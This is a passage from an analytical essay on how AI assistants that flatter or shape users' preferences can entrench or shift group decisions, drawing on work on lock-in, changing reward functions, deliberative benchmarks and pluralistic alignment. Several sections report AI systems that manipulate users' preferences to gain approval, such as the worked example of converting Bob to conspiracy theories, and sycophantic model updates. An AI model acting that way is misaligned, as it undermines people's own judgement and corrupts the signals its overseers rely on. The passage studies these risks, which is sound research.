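units across the group. If this number is above 1, old evidence multiplies faster than new evidence can arrive, and early errors become permanent. Qiu and colleagues proved that the group then has no chance of converging on the truth. At 1 or below, it is certain to do so.

With 100 users, the loop locks in if λ₁ and λ₂ are both just above 0.1. With a single user, it locks in only if λ₁λ₂ is above 1, so at least one side must trust the other's estimate more than its own. A personal assistant that learns only from its own user is therefore much less prone to lock-in, though the researchers note that it can still happen. They add that trust may fall as groups grow, since a poll of five million people may sway someone less than a private talk with five friends. Fact-checking and outside information would also work against the loop.

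### Simulations and chat logs

Qiu and colleagues then simulated the loop with 100 copies of a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano. Each copy held an opinion taken from a Reddit debate and repeatedly consulted an "authority", another copy that summarised everyone's opinions. On all four topics, the group's opinions converged near one end of the scale. On the legacy of the US Supreme Court justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, the average opinion rose from near 0.5 to around 0.9 over 200 rounds.

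Averaging everyone's views equally would have left this group near 0.5, so the language model itself probably contributed to the shift. *Redundancy Is Not Independence* (2026) also found in simulations that language-model agents running alone lost an average of 44% of the variance in their opinions over ten rounds, almost all of it by the second round. Agents in groups lost between 70% and 86%. Interaction clearly had an effect, but a simulation without solo agents for comparison will overstate it.

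For evidence about people, Qiu and colleagues used WildChat, a year of logs from a website that gave access to ChatGPT models, covering 837,989 conversations with 167,062 users. They extracted the concepts in users' messages, arranged them in a tree from general to specific, and measured diversity by how far apart two randomly chosen concepts tend to be. Their main analysis covered concepts related to morality, politics or religion.

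Diversity on this measure fell over time in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in conversations with GPT-3.5. The stronger evidence comes from the three dates when the website switched to a newer version of a model. The trend in diversity turned downwards at each date, though for one GPT-3.5 update this was not clear on most of the other measures. Among the most active 1% of users, updates appeared to reduce diversity on all six measures, but only two of the estimates were statistically significant.

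There are several other possible explanations:

- A new version may attract different users or different tasks.
- People may move specialised work from one model to another, as the researchers suggest may partly explain the contrast between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5.
- A new version can differ from the old one in many ways that have nothing to do with training on users' words.
- Messages show what people ask about, which can become less varied even if their beliefs don't.

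*The Lock-in Hypothesis* was "prompted by observations of diversity loss" in ChatGPT usage data, according to its workshop abstract. If those data were WildChat, the researchers partly tested the hypothesis on the data that led them to it, which also weakens the test. They describe their evidence as early-stage and call for randomised experiments with people.

Later work has tested only parts of the loop. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) cites an experiment in which AI-only groups lost diversity as they revised stories, while mixed human-AI groups kept a better balance between creativity and diversity. It also cites preliminary evidence that opinions end up less polarised in mixed networks. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026) modelled writing style mathematically and found that retraining one shared model on everyone's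 text left the least diversity, while personalised feedback preserved the most. None of these studies changed people's views with a model, retrained the model on those people's words, and then measured their views again.

### Which verdicts become more stable

Entrenchment mainly preserves verdicts that discussion or experience would otherwise overturn. In the fickle group of nine, one person changes their mind each year, so the choice keeps alternating between A and B. An assistant that kept this person attached to their current preference would end the cycle, but the same effect would also preserve a bad decision. If Carla's assistant keeps reminding her why she first wanted tools, she may never act on discovering that she rarely borrows any, and the tools plan will keep its three-to-two majority.

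If sycophancy also makes people more extreme, verdicts based on rankings stay the same because nobody reorders their options, but the welfare sum can change. Suppose each workshop member rates whichever of tools and split they prefer one point higher and the other one point lower. The split plan's lead over the tools plan shrinks from 33–22 to 32–23, because three members prefer tools and only two prefer the split. Unequal use of an echoing assistant is a greater threat to a verdict, because the heaviest users can shift the group towards a different result before everyone's preferences stop changing.

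When members' preferences converge, the verdict becomes more stable because its margin widens. If all five members come to rank the plans in the same order, majority rule, the Borda count and the welfare sum will all pick the same winner, and three people would have to change their preference to reverse a majority vote between two plans. Which plan wins may depend on whose words trained the assistant. The margin is also less secure than it looks if a new version of the model can shift all five members' preferences at once.

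Envy-freeness is the exception, because the split plan is envy-free only while the members want different things. An assistant that entrenches their differences therefore helps to keep it envy-free. If all five come to prefer tools, Dov and Esther will envy the other three.

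## Which preferences should count after they have changed

Dov and Esther's envy would be based on preferences they did not have when the members chose the split plan. Whether their complaint is fair depends on which preferences count, the old or the new.

A smaller case shows how much it can matter which preferences count. Ana and Dov are dividing one toolkit and one place on a course. In January, Ana takes the toolkit and Dov takes the place. In February, each talks to the assistant, and by March each would rather have what the other has.

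| Month | Ana's ratings (toolkit / course) | Dov's ratings (toolkit / course) | Envy-free division |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 7 / 4 | 4 / 7 | toolkit to Ana, course to Dov |
| March | 4 / 8 | 8 / 4 | course to Ana, toolkit to Dov |

Neither person envies the other by January's ratings, but both do by March's. The division they chose has a higher welfare sum than the opposite one in January, 14 to 8, but a lower one in March, 8 to 16. They would probably swap in March if they still could, and few people would object. But suppose the course has already started and they can't.

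An aggregation rule can't determine which month's preferences to use, because it can be applied to either profile. If we use both profiles and treat January's Ana and March's Ana as two voters, and likewise for Dov, a majority vote ends in a two-all tie. If we instead add up the ratings with equal weight on each month, the opposite division wins by 24 to 22. If January gets more than 4/7 of the weight, the original division wins. Somebody has to set the weights before applying the rule, and Ana and Dov would disagree about what they should be.

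In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, the philosopher Richard Pettigrew defends weighing up past, present and future selves in this way when a person's values change. Tan and colleagues cite him on how hard it is to choose the weights, and object that the approach overlooks the practical unity that makes someone a single person. In March, Dov can regret what he wanted in January or feel bound by it, and neither is much like having a stranger's preferences outweigh his own.

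### Bob and the conspiracy theories

Developers usually avoid the problem by assuming that a user's preferences stay the same. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens when they change. It extends the Markov decision process, a standard model in which a system repeatedly chooses an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. The extended model adds the user's "cognitive state" θ, which covers preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each θ has its own reward function R_θ, so an action can change both the user's situation and the standard by which the user judges it.

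In their main example, a system can show a man called Bob conspiracy theories, which turns him into a believer, or do nothing, which returns him to his original outlook. Bob's original reward function gives −100 each time the system shows him conspiracy theories. The believer's gives +100. Doing nothing counts as 0. Suppose the system shows him conspiracy theories ten times in a row:

| Preferences used to judge all ten actions | Total |
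|---|---|
| Bob's initial preferences | −1,000 |
| Bob's preferences at the time of each action | +800 |
| Bob's final preferences | +1,000 |

The middle row is the sum of R_θ(t) over all the steps, where θ(t) is Bob's state at step t. It is a natural objective because it evaluates each step by the preferences of the person experiencing it. Over H steps it comes to 100 × (H − 2), so a system that plans three or more steps ahead does better by influencing Bob than by leaving him alone. The system will do this without being told to, because a long run of later approval adds more to the sum than one early objection subtracts. Recommender systems trained to maximise clicks over time have roughly this objective, since each click comes from the user as they are at that moment.

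Carroll and colleagues proved a more general result for people whose preferences can change once and never change back. If the best long-run average reward after the change is higher than the system could get without it, a system that plans far enough ahead will cause the change. Planning less far ahead removes some of these incentives but creates others. Clickbait, for instance, brings reward immediately but loses the user's trust later, so only a short-sighted system would choose it.

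A reasonable argument for judging everything by *later* preferences is that people often understand an experience better in hindsight. In Bob's case, though, this makes influence worthwhile even over a single step, because Bob judges the result with the preferences the system has just given him. Carroll and colleagues think the usual way of training chatbots on human comparisons resembles this objective. Raters judge an answer after reading it, so an answer that wins them over by flattery can score well.

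Initial preferences look safer, since changing someone's mind cannot change the score. People also sometimes want their earlier preferences to bind them. In another of the paper's examples, Alice asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food, then later tells it to forget all that and order fast food. An assistant that always obeyed her latest request could not hold her to her original plan.

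But suppose Bob is already a believer when the developer records his preferences. The policy that best satisfies those preferences will keep him one, and draw him back in if he loses interest. Recording his preferences again a year later may not help, because by then he will ask for more of the same. Carroll and colleagues call this *lock-in*. A therapy chatbot trained on a client's initial preferences could likewise keep encouraging unhealthy ways of thinking that he would otherwise have come to question.

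Judging by initial preferences can even favour a change that the person will hate. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, though it would not make him happy. An assistant that acts on this initial preference encourages him to write. Once he is living as a poet, he dislikes it, scoring it −10 per step, but the assistant keeps him writing because the original Derek would have approved.

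### Eight objectives compared

Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives that a designer might choose. The middle column below shows how each one applies to Bob when he starts without an interest in conspiracy theories. The system plans at least three steps ahead, except under the short-sighted objective.

| Preferences that count | What the system does to Bob | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
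| Those held at each moment | converts him | rewards making people easier to please |
| Final ones | converts him | ignores all earlier objections |
| Initial ones | leaves him alone | can lock people in |
| Those he would have had without the system | leaves him alone | gives no credit for helping people improve on that path |
| Those held at each moment, but the system may not alter how they develop | leaves him alone | often permits nothing but inaction |
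| Those held at each moment, looking one step ahead | leaves him alone | permits clickbait, and makes the system less capable |
| One privileged set | depends on the set | somebody has to pick it |
| All those he could come to have, each with a veto | leaves him alone | often permits nothing but inaction |

The last objective is the researchers' own attempt to avoid the problem. A policy is *unambiguously desirable* if every reward function the person could come to have rates it at least as highly as doing nothing. The system picks one of these policies such that switching to another of them could not raise the rating under one reward function without lowering it under another. This allows some influence. For example, a tutor may change what a pupil cares about, provided the pupil would approve both before and after the change.

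The veto is also a weakness of this objective, because it can block changes that would help the user. If a woman has come to believe that a wife should obey, her present self can veto any conversation that might change her mind, and her situation stays as it is. Carroll and colleagues accept that this objective is very conservative. They conclude that each of the eight objectives either risks undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical, even if the designer knows exactly how the user's preferences will change. Better data about users would therefore not solve the problem.

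### Measuring progress when tastes change

Economists met the same difficulty much earlier, because they judge policies by how well they satisfy people's preferences. Harsanyi was one of a few who raised it in economics journals in the 1950s, with *Welfare economics of variable tastes* (1953). McCain points out in *Endogenous Preference and Coalition Formation* that most theorists still kept using fixed preferences as the standard for both efficiency and fairness. Bowles argued in *Endogenous Preferences* (1998) that if an institution shapes what people want, nobody can predict or coherently evaluate its effects while holding those wants constant.

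Carl Christian von Weizsäcker compared changing preferences to a measuring rod whose length depends on the table it measures. Such a rod might still be useful if we knew how it stretched, so he kept preferences as the standard but, in *The Welfare Economics of Adaptive Preferences* (2005), asked which changes are improvements rather than which state is best. A person is on an *improving path* if, at each moment, their current preferences rank what they have now at least as high as what they had just before, and strictly higher at the last step.

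A series of improvements can form a circle. Suppose Dov prefers welding whenever he is doing pottery, and pottery whenever he is doing welding. Each switch is an improvement by the preferences he has when he makes it, yet after two switches he is back where he started. The fickle group of nine voters went round in the same way. Von Weizsäcker calls preferences *adaptive* when such circles can't happen, which tends to be the case if people value something more once they have it. Examples include sour grapes, habit and familiarity. He proved that if preferences are adaptive and some technical assumptions hold, there is a single fixed ranking of all possible bundles of goods, in which one bundle ranks above another exactly when a series of improvements leads from the second to the first.

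One of those assumptions is that, for any given budget, a person ends up with the same tastes wherever they began. The loyal group violates this assumption, because whether its members end up preferring A or B depends on which they chose first. So the theorem leaves out the cases in which it is hardest to say which preferences should count. In a later draft, *Freedom, Wealth and Adaptive Preferences*, von Weizsäcker (2013) acknowledges that people in this position may settle on something better than the nearby alternatives but not the best available.

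*A Quiet Revolution in Welfare Economics*, by Albert and Hahnel, describes a more basic objection from the economist Robert Pollak. A non-smoker would refuse to start smoking three packs of cigarettes a day but might try half a pack. Once used to that, he might move up to a whole pack, and eventually to three. Each step is an improvement by his tastes at the time. Pollak would not conclude that the smoker is better off, and thought he took the steps only because he did not understand how habits form. Pollak was replying to a 1971 version of the theory, but his objection applies just as well to the 2005 version. It also describes well what could go wrong when someone talks to an assistant every day.

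The theory is also limited as a guide to fairness. When it is extended to several people, a path counts as an improvement if everyone's position improves, even if one person gains far more than another. Von Weizsäcker notes that this builds in a "no envy assumption". We could use the theory to judge whether the workshop's members are all better off than last year, but not whether Dov has reason to envy Ana.

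The 2013 draft gives the best argument for counting later preferences. It describes projects, such as new products, that most citizens would reject beforehand but be glad of afterwards. If only earlier preferences counted, a society might turn down every such project and stagnate. But Bob's conversion fits the same description, since he would have rejected it beforehand and is glad of it now.

People may also be content afterwards even though the options they were offered were biased. Albert and Hahnel develop a suggestion by the economist Herbert Gintis that a close match between what people want and what they get may be a sign of stability rather than efficiency. Suppose the workshop's landlord subsidises tools but not courses. Members who expect this to continue have a reason to develop an interest in tools. A year later they ask for more tools, and the subsidy seems to be giving them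 what they want. Albert and Hahnel proved that in their model such a bias does more damage than it would if tastes were fixed, and that the damage grows over time. The bias is also harder to notice, because people may forget that they adjusted. The standard efficiency results for competitive markets still hold when tastes change, provided that no such bias exists and people foresee the changes.

### When everyone prefers the other option

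The workshop's members could also think further ahead and choose the plan that will work out best for the people they will become. In *Social Choice with Changing Preferences*, Kulkarni and Neth (2020) model this with a planner who repeatedly chooses an option for a group. Each choice affects the group's next preference profile, and the planner knows how likely each possible profile is. They propose that the planner maximise the expected total of everyone's welfare over time, giving somewhat less weight to later periods.

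To justify adding up welfare, they adapt a classic set of axioms for ranking options within a profile. Two are Arrow's conditions on unanimous preferences and irrelevant alternatives, restated for amounts of welfare. The others require the ranking to stay the same if the planner relabels the people, or rescales everyone's welfare by the same factor and shifts each person's scale up or down. Only rankings by total welfare satisfy all the axioms.

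A planner who follows this proposal will sometimes choose an option that every member likes less. Suppose all five members would rate tools at 6 and courses at 5 this year. Their tastes would then change, so that they would rate next year's best plan at 4 after a year of tools, or at 8 after a year of courses. If next year counts for 90% as much as this year, tools are worth 5 × (6 + 0.9 × 4) = 48 and courses are worth 5 × (5 + 0.9 × 8) = 61. The planner therefore chooses courses, even though all five members prefer tools this year.

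At that moment, this violates *Pareto optimality*, the requirement never to choose an option when everybody prefers another. The computer scientists David Parkes and Ariel Procaccia had argued that an organisation should respect the requirement at every point. Kulkarni and Neth reply that it may suit a series of votes but is not compelling when the aim is long-run welfare. They have a good point if a year of courses would give people skills they would enjoy using. The members might even vote for courses if asked to compare the whole two years instead of just this year's plans.

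The reply is much weaker if the courses would only make people easier to please. With one person and no discounting, the proposal is the same as maximising Bob's approval at each moment, and a planner who followed it would convert him too. The axioms don't prevent this, because they concern only how options rank within a profile. If the planner added 100 points to every option whenever the members love courses, no ranking within any profile would change and no axiom would be broken, but the planner would have a strong reason to make people love courses. Kulkarni and Neth's formula excludes such a bonus by treating the same total alike in every profile. That is a judgement about how to compare a person's welfare before and after their tastes change, which was the original problem.

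### Preferences that people endorse on reflection

Perhaps Ana and Dov should ask which of their preferences they would still endorse after thinking them over. Gintis observed that people have preferences about their own preferences. In an example that Albert and Hahnel quote, someone wishes to care more for poetry because it is cheap and the people who love it seem to get so much out of it. If this person later comes to love poetry, the earlier wish is a reason to count the new preference, and there is no such reason to count Bob's belief in conspiracy theories.

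Reflection works best when a preference changes because the person learned something. If Ana wanted the toolkit only because she thought the workshop's lathe was about to fail, and the assistant correctly told her that it would last for years, then even her January self would presumably agree that her March preference is the better guide. Tan and colleagues recommend aiming at such informed preferences where possible. They add that people also drift, choose a new way of life, or adapt to a place that oppresses them, and that the new preferences need not be any better informed than the old ones. If Ana and Dov each simply acquired a new taste in February, more thought may lead each of them to endorse whatever they want at the time.

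Influence can also produce reflective approval, as it did for the obedient wife in Colburn's discussion of sour grapes. Someone who reflects in conversation with an assistant gives the assistant a second opportunity to affect the result.

### Can influence be legitimate without a view of fairness?

Many people would say that the preferences Ana and Dov had in March should count if the assistant influenced them in an acceptable way, and that otherwise their January preferences should. This seems right in clear cases. If the assistant lied to Ana about the course, her new preference is a poor basis for any verdict. If it answered her questions honestly, her change of mind is no reason to ignore what she now prefers. But a test of acceptable influence may itself depend on a view of what is fair, and using it to decide what fairness requires would then be circular.

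We can't tell good influence from bad by the pattern of preferences alone. Carroll and colleagues point out that the influence in Bob's case can look desirable if we change the story and keep the numbers. Suppose Bob dreads exercise, loves it once someone has pushed him into a first session, and dreads it again whenever he stops. The payoffs are still −100 and +100, but many of us would now side with the Bob who loves exercise. We must be relying on something outside the model, such as the belief that exercise is good for people.

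One proposal is to compare the person's preferences with those they would have had without the assistant. This can be done without deciding who should get the toolkit. But it treats every other influence as neutral, and Bowles gives reasons to doubt that. Markets, workplaces and schools all shape what people value. In one experiment he cites, Paul Breer and Edwin Locke changed people's attitudes to matters as remote as family life in under four hours by giving them different kinds of tasks. If Dov prefers courses because his employer has spent years telling him that he is no good with his hands, there is no special reason to favour the preference he had before talking to the assistant.

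At the other extreme, we could ignore what caused a preference. Von Weizsäcker takes this view of free choices in general and uses the secret ballot as the model. A vote counts whatever led the voter to cast it, and so should any other choice within a person's rights. This protects people from officials who would discount their opinions as the product of bad influences. But someone still has to decide what counts as pressure, which the secret ballot is meant to prevent, and which choices are a person's own to make. Von Weizsäcker relies on a system of rights for this, including property rights, which already embody a view about who is entitled to what.

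A third approach judges a changed preference by how the conversation went. Some of its standards assume nothing about which shares are fair, such as a ban on lying or Colburn's requirement that people could keep the preference while knowing its true explanation. These standards rule out the worst cases but don't settle many others. The assistant might tell Ana nothing false but mention only the advantages of courses, or Ana might be able to afford ten hours with a better assistant while Dov gets ten minutes with a free one. To say what is wrong in these cases, we need to say how much information and attention Ana and Dov were each owed, which is itself a question of fairness.

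A complete account of legitimate influence probably needs some view of fairness, but that view can be limited. A rule that both sides of a dispute should have equal access to honest and balanced advice does not determine who gets the toolkit. The rule is circular only if we call the advice balanced because we like the resulting division. The workshop could avoid that by agreeing on its rules for advice in January, before anyone knew how the conversations would turn out. Even so, two people could have fair conversations and still end up wanting each other's share, and the rule would then have to specify whether their new preferences replace the old ones.

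### Tests that do not use preferences

One alternative is to compare what people have instead of what they prefer. If the toolkit and the course place each cost $2,000, Ana and Dov have equal resources, and nothing they say to an assistant will change that. Under this test, people are responsible for their own tastes, so they can't claim a larger share by cultivating expensive ones or lose out by learning to be content with little.

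Prices, however, depend on what people want. If everyone in town consults an assistant that recommends courses, the price of courses may rise, and shares that were equal in January may be unequal in March. Equal resources can also benefit people very differently, since a $2,000 course is worth little to someone who can't get up the stairs to the classroom.

A capability test looks instead at what each person is able to do, so it would count the stairs. It is also the best test for people who have learned not to complain, which is why Sen and Nussbaum turned to capabilities. Conversation can't change the verdict by changing what people want, but it can by giving them knowledge or skills, which seems proper. The hard case is someone who fully understands an opportunity and sincerely doesn't want it. Someone also has to decide which capabilities belong on the list, and if they decide by asking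 the public, the verdict again depends on opinions that can change.

Bhatt, Ogaki and Yaguchi, in *Introducing Virtue Ethics into Normative Economics for Models with Endogenous Preferences* (2017), would add a different standard, the cultivation of good character. This would let us prefer the Bob who takes up exercise to the Bob who takes up conspiracy theories, but we would have to agree on what good character is. In a paper published after the comparison of eight objectives, Tan and colleagues, including Carroll, would judge an AI system by the standards that suit its role, such as those of a good assistant, and would have everyone with a stake in the system negotiate them. The question then becomes how the assistant ought to behave, rather than which set of preferences is right. Ana and Dov could use this approach to judge whether the assistant had treated them properly in February, but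 not to decide who should have the toolkit in March.

Judging fairness by resources or capabilities does not help much with this question either. Both divisions give Ana and Dov shares that cost the same, and neither leaves anyone without an important capability, so both count as fair by either measure in January and again in March. These verdicts are stable because they ignore what Ana and Dov want, which is the one thing that has changed. Ignoring preferences is a great advantage when the stakes are an abusive marriage or dirty water, but there is little else to judge by when dividing a toolkit and a place on a course.

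## Rules for assistants and for collecting preferences

The workshop's members may never agree on whether the preferences from January or from March should count. They can still choose an assistant whose developer has tried to limit its influence, and measure how much it has. If the verdict is the same with and without the assistant, they have much less to argue about.

### What developers ask of their assistants

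OpenAI publishes the Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave. In October 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a revision organised around five values. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), one is human agency, which means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

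Two of the Spec's defaults are relevant to a group's vote. The model should approach questions objectively, which would reduce any slant that reaches all the voters at once. It may argue from a particular perspective if a user or developer explicitly asks, but it should not guess that people want this from what they seem to like hearing. Not guessing would reduce sycophancy. However, developers can still ask for a slant. If the workshop's landlord built the members' assistant on an OpenAI model, he could tell it to argue for tools.

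OpenAI also wants its models to help people reflect without deciding for them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage about a user who might later regret sending an angry email. The model can raise that possibility, but it should not treat its prediction of what the user will decide as a decision the user has already made. OpenAI's reason is that a model that privately works out what someone "really" wants substitutes its own judgement for theirs, "risking paternalism or worse". An assistant that followed this rule could not turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist on the grounds that he would be glad afterwards. It would still choose which considerations to raise, and in the Yale study even accurate summaries shifted readers' opinions.

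Reliance on an assistant is harder to regulate because people often want it. Carla may not have time to compare three plans and just want to know which one to vote for. The assistant supports human agency by default, but she can presumably ask for a recommendation and get one. If all five members do this, the vote mostly records what the assistant recommended, even though the assistant did what each of them asked.

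Mowshowitz contrasts the Spec's rules of action with Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, which emphasises character and virtue. A rule such as "take a side only on request" is easier to check than character, since a reader can see from a conversation whether the assistant broke it. Good character might help more in cases that no rule covers, but it takes many conversations to judge.

A published standard only describes what a developer is aiming for. OpenAI acknowledges that its models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", and KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) points out that people can find out how closely the models follow it only by using them. *SpecEval* (2025) gives an example from April 2025, when an update made GPT-4o sycophantic although OpenAI's specification ruled this out.

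Even an assistant that kept to the rules perfectly would need some idea of what counts as neutral. Take the 100 people who each moved one fifth of the way towards a common source. Before they consulted it, the plan was losing by 43 to 57. Here are three positions that a developer could defend as neutral:

| What "neutral" means | Source's position | Vote afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Halfway between yes and no | 0.5 | 43–57 |
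| The public's average view | 0.45 | 43–57 |
| The weight of the evidence, if it moderately favours the plan | 0.6 | 55–45 |

Most people would want the assistant to follow the evidence on a factual question, such as how long the lathe will last. Evidence helps less in deciding whether Dov deserves a course more than Ana deserves a drill. Even if the assistant gives both sides of that question equal space, it has still chosen which two sides to present.

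### Deliberative polls as a yardstick

*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) tests whether talking to an assistant changes people's views in the way that a well-run public discussion does. This avoids having to define a neutral answer. The comparison is with four American deliberative polls from 2019 to 2023, which supplied 65 policy proposals on 12 topics, including taxes, energy, voting reform and how chatbots should behave.

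The researchers recruited 4,088 Americans and gave each person one topic and one of six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Everyone rated the proposals on their topic from 0 to 10. Three quarters then discussed the topic with the model for about ten minutes on average, and the rest chatted with it about travel. Afterwards, everyone rated the proposals again.

Proposals that had gained support in the deliberative polls tended to gain support in the conversations too. This association was statistically significant for both the chatbot proposals and the other proposals. There was no sign of it among people who had talked about travel, so the effect came from discussing the topic, not just from using a chatbot or answering the questions twice. The six models had very similar effects on opinion, although participants liked some much more than others, and GPT-5 got some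 of the lowest ratings.

The polls had brought people's views closer together, reducing the standard deviation by 0.13 of a point, but the conversations increased it by 0.10 to 0.11, though the difference from the travel group fell just short of significance. The gap between Democrats and Republicans shrank by 0.31 of a point in the polls but did not shrink in the conversations. Hewitt and colleagues suggest sycophancy as a possible cause, since a chatbot may contradict people less than a neighbour with opposing views would, but they did not test this.

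Such an association is also a rather loose test. Suppose that deliberation raises support for three proposals by 6, 4 and 2 points, and that an assistant changes it by +1, −1 and −3. The correlation is perfect because the assistant's effect is always 5 points lower, but the assistant lowers support for two proposals that deliberation made more popular. A match between average changes is also weak evidence of how a majority would vote, because that depends on the people whose views are near the middle.

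Why should deliberation be the standard at all? Hewitt and colleagues give three reasons:

- People can accept the process without first agreeing on which way opinion should move.
- Participants learn facts and hear arguments they would otherwise have missed.
- If participants change their minds, they do so mainly because of reasons they themselves accept.

These are good reasons for trusting a poll's result, but they aren't automatically reasons to trust an assistant that produces the same result. Flattery or many doubtful claims could move opinion in the same direction as a weekend of careful discussion. Hewitt and colleagues recognise this and advise developers against training models to match the polls. They also concede that somebody has to choose what goes into the briefing materials, that the ideal behind the polls comes from Western liberal democracy, and that polls go out of date.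 They left out immigration because the relevant facts had changed too much.

An assistant could do better than the polls, for example by knowing something the experts on the panel didn't, and still get a worse score on the benchmark for it. Hewitt and colleagues therefore want people to investigate large differences one at a time, and to worry most about those that benefit the company that made the model. The benchmark is a reasonable way to flag differences for this kind of investigation, but it would be a poor definition of fair influence.

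### A jury that follows public opinion

DeliberationBench compares a model with polls taken at one time. Freedman (2026), in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, addresses what happens when people's values later change and a model trained on the old ones holds them back. Retraining a large model each time values change would be expensive, so Freedman proposes a cheaper three-stage method.

**Learning what people differ about.** A developer collects many people's comparisons between answers and fits a small number of shared scoring functions to them. Only the weights, which represent how much each function matters to a person, vary between people. Suppose one function scores practical usefulness and the other equal treatment. An answer recommending the tools plan scores 1 for usefulness and 0 for equal treatment, while one recommending the split plan scores 0.6 and 1. If Ana's weights are 1 for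 usefulness and 0.2 for equal treatment, her total is 1.0 for the tools answer and 0.8 for the split answer.

**A jury can choose the answer.** The model writes several candidate answers to a question, a jury ranks them, and a voting rule picks the winner. The jurors are personal scoring functions like Ana's, so nobody has to be present to vote. Freedman mainly uses instant runoff because near-duplicate answers don't split the vote.

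**Updating the jury.** Later, new people answer a few of the original questions. The developer keeps the shared functions, estimates only the new people's weights, and adds these people to the pool of jurors. If somebody like Ana now had weights of 0.8 and 0.5, they would score tools at 0.8 and the split at 0.98, and vote for the split.

Since the jury votes with rankings, only the relative sizes of a juror's weights matter. Doubling all of them doesn't change the juror's ranking. The method therefore suits majority rule or the Borda count but cannot produce a welfare sum. It can also miss a new concern that the original scoring functions don't cover.

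Freedman tested the method on simulated people from the sixteenth, twentieth and twenty-first centuries, whose weights on six moral concerns she chose by hand. With twenty comparisons per person, the estimated scoring functions ordered 86–91% of pairs of answers correctly. She then formed juries of 30. When all jurors came from one century, the four voting rules had the same most frequent winner in seven of nine cases. When jurors came from all three centuries, the rules had the same most frequent winner for only one of three questions. On gender equality, instant runoff most often chose the sixteenth-century jury's favourite, while the Borda count most often chose the twentieth-century jury's. These results illustrate how the method behaves, but they are not evidence about how real values change.

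Keeping old jurors for too long is therefore risky, and Freedman proposes dropping them after ω rounds of recruitment. She proved a limit on how far the jury can be from the current population. The limit is the sum of the error in estimating jurors' weights, the error from having a finite jury, and a term for out-of-date jurors,

(ω − 1)δ / 2,

where δ is the most that the population can move in one round. The newest jurors are not out of date at all, the next newest by at most δ, and so on, and the formula is the average. If δ is 0.02, a window of five rounds adds at most 0.04 and a window of 11 adds at most 0.10. Shorter windows leave fewer jurors and so a larger sampling error.

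### When the assistant follows its own influence

Freedman measures success by the distance between the jury and the current population. In her model, she deliberately leaves open why the population's preferences have changed. If the assistant changed them, a jury that tracks the population perfectly will also reflect the assistant's influence.

A simple averaging model, derived from assumptions rather than from data about users, suggests how much this could matter. Let u be the average support a plan would have without the assistant. In each round, average support moves a fraction α of the way toward the assistant's position and a fraction r of the way back toward u. Suppose also that the assistant's answers are s above its target, perhaps because the model that writes the candidate answers is slanted and the jury can choose only among those candidates.

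If the developer fixes the target at u, average support settles at

u + αs / (α + r).

If the target is always the current average, support settles at

u + αs / r.

If α = 0.2, r = 0.1 and s = 0.03, the fixed assistant raises support by 0.02 and the tracking assistant raises it by 0.06. With u = 0.46, average support reaches 0.48 with the fixed assistant and 0.52 with the tracking one, so a plan that needs 0.5 passes only with the tracking assistant. In both cases the jury may match the public exactly, which would make its tracking error zero.

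The comparison reverses if the assistant has no slant and people's own views change. A tracking assistant then does not affect the average view, whereas a fixed one keeps pulling people back towards their old views, which is the lock-in Freedman wants to prevent. Developers could get some of both benefits by recruiting some jurors who have not discussed the subject with the assistant and checking whether their votes differ from everyone else's.

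### Limits on how preferences may change

A developer could restrict how an assistant may change people's preferences, instead of accepting whatever changes occur. Kanwal and Tran (2026) propose this in *Constructive Alignment* because they think some influence is unavoidable. They argue that preferences have several layers, from passing wants through practical goals to identity and lasting values, and that people form them partly by interacting with other people and with technology.

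Their model extends the one Carroll and colleagues used for Bob. It adds the layers, treats beliefs separately from preferences, and distinguishes what the assistant does from how designers set up the interaction. If the workshop's assistant always lists tools first because a designer wrote the menu that way, the influence comes from the design, and retraining the assistant may not remove it.

The system then tries to improve people's wellbeing within limits on how their preferences may develop. Kanwal and Tran want this development to be coherent, endorsed on reflection, based on sound beliefs, protected from manipulation and empowering. They give formulas for the first two:

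- *Inner coherence* adds up the disagreement between a person's layers over time and requires the total to stay below a set level.
- *Reflective endorsement* asks how dissatisfied the person is, at the end, with everything that happened, and requires this to stay below a set level too.

Suppose Ana's immediate wants put the tools plan first, then split, then courses, while her lasting values put split first, then tools, then courses. The two layers disagree about one of the three pairs, tools and split. An assistant could remove the disagreement by helping her act on her values or by talking her out of caring what Dov and Esther get. Kanwal and Tran clearly intend the first, since in their example, someone whose long working hours undermine the family life the income was meant to support revises the work goal. But their formula for coherence gives both outcomes the same score.

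Reflective endorsement has a similar weakness. Bob the believer looks back on his conversion with approval, so the conversion passes. A woman who has fully accepted that a wife should obey may pass both tests. Kanwal and Tran mention alternatives, such as requiring endorsement over a period instead of only at the end, but cases like these still have to be handled by the limits on manipulation and false belief. Applying those limits requires someone to decide which influence is legitimate and to set the permitted levels. Nobody can observe a person's layers of preference directly, so the system also has to infer them from behaviour and conversation that it has already affected.

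### A before-and-after audit

A group that wants to know whether an assistant changed its verdict can find out more directly. A simple audit has five steps:

1. Before anyone discusses the question with the assistant, ask everyone privately for their preferences.
2. Choose people at random to use the assistant. The others form a comparison group that decides without it.
3. Ask everyone the same questions again.
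4. Apply the same aggregation rule to each group's profile, before and after.
5. Report each verdict with its margin.

Hewitt and colleagues already carried out the first three steps in their experiment. But they report changes in average attitudes, which don't show whether any collective decision would have been different.

Suppose that a national association of workshops has to choose between tools and the split plan, and that 2,000 members take part in an audit. These are invented results, with votes for tools first:

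| Group | Before | After | Winner after | Switches needed to reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the assistant (1,000) | 520–480 | 470–530 | split | 31 |
| Without the assistant (1,000) | 520–480 | 505–495 | tools | 6 |

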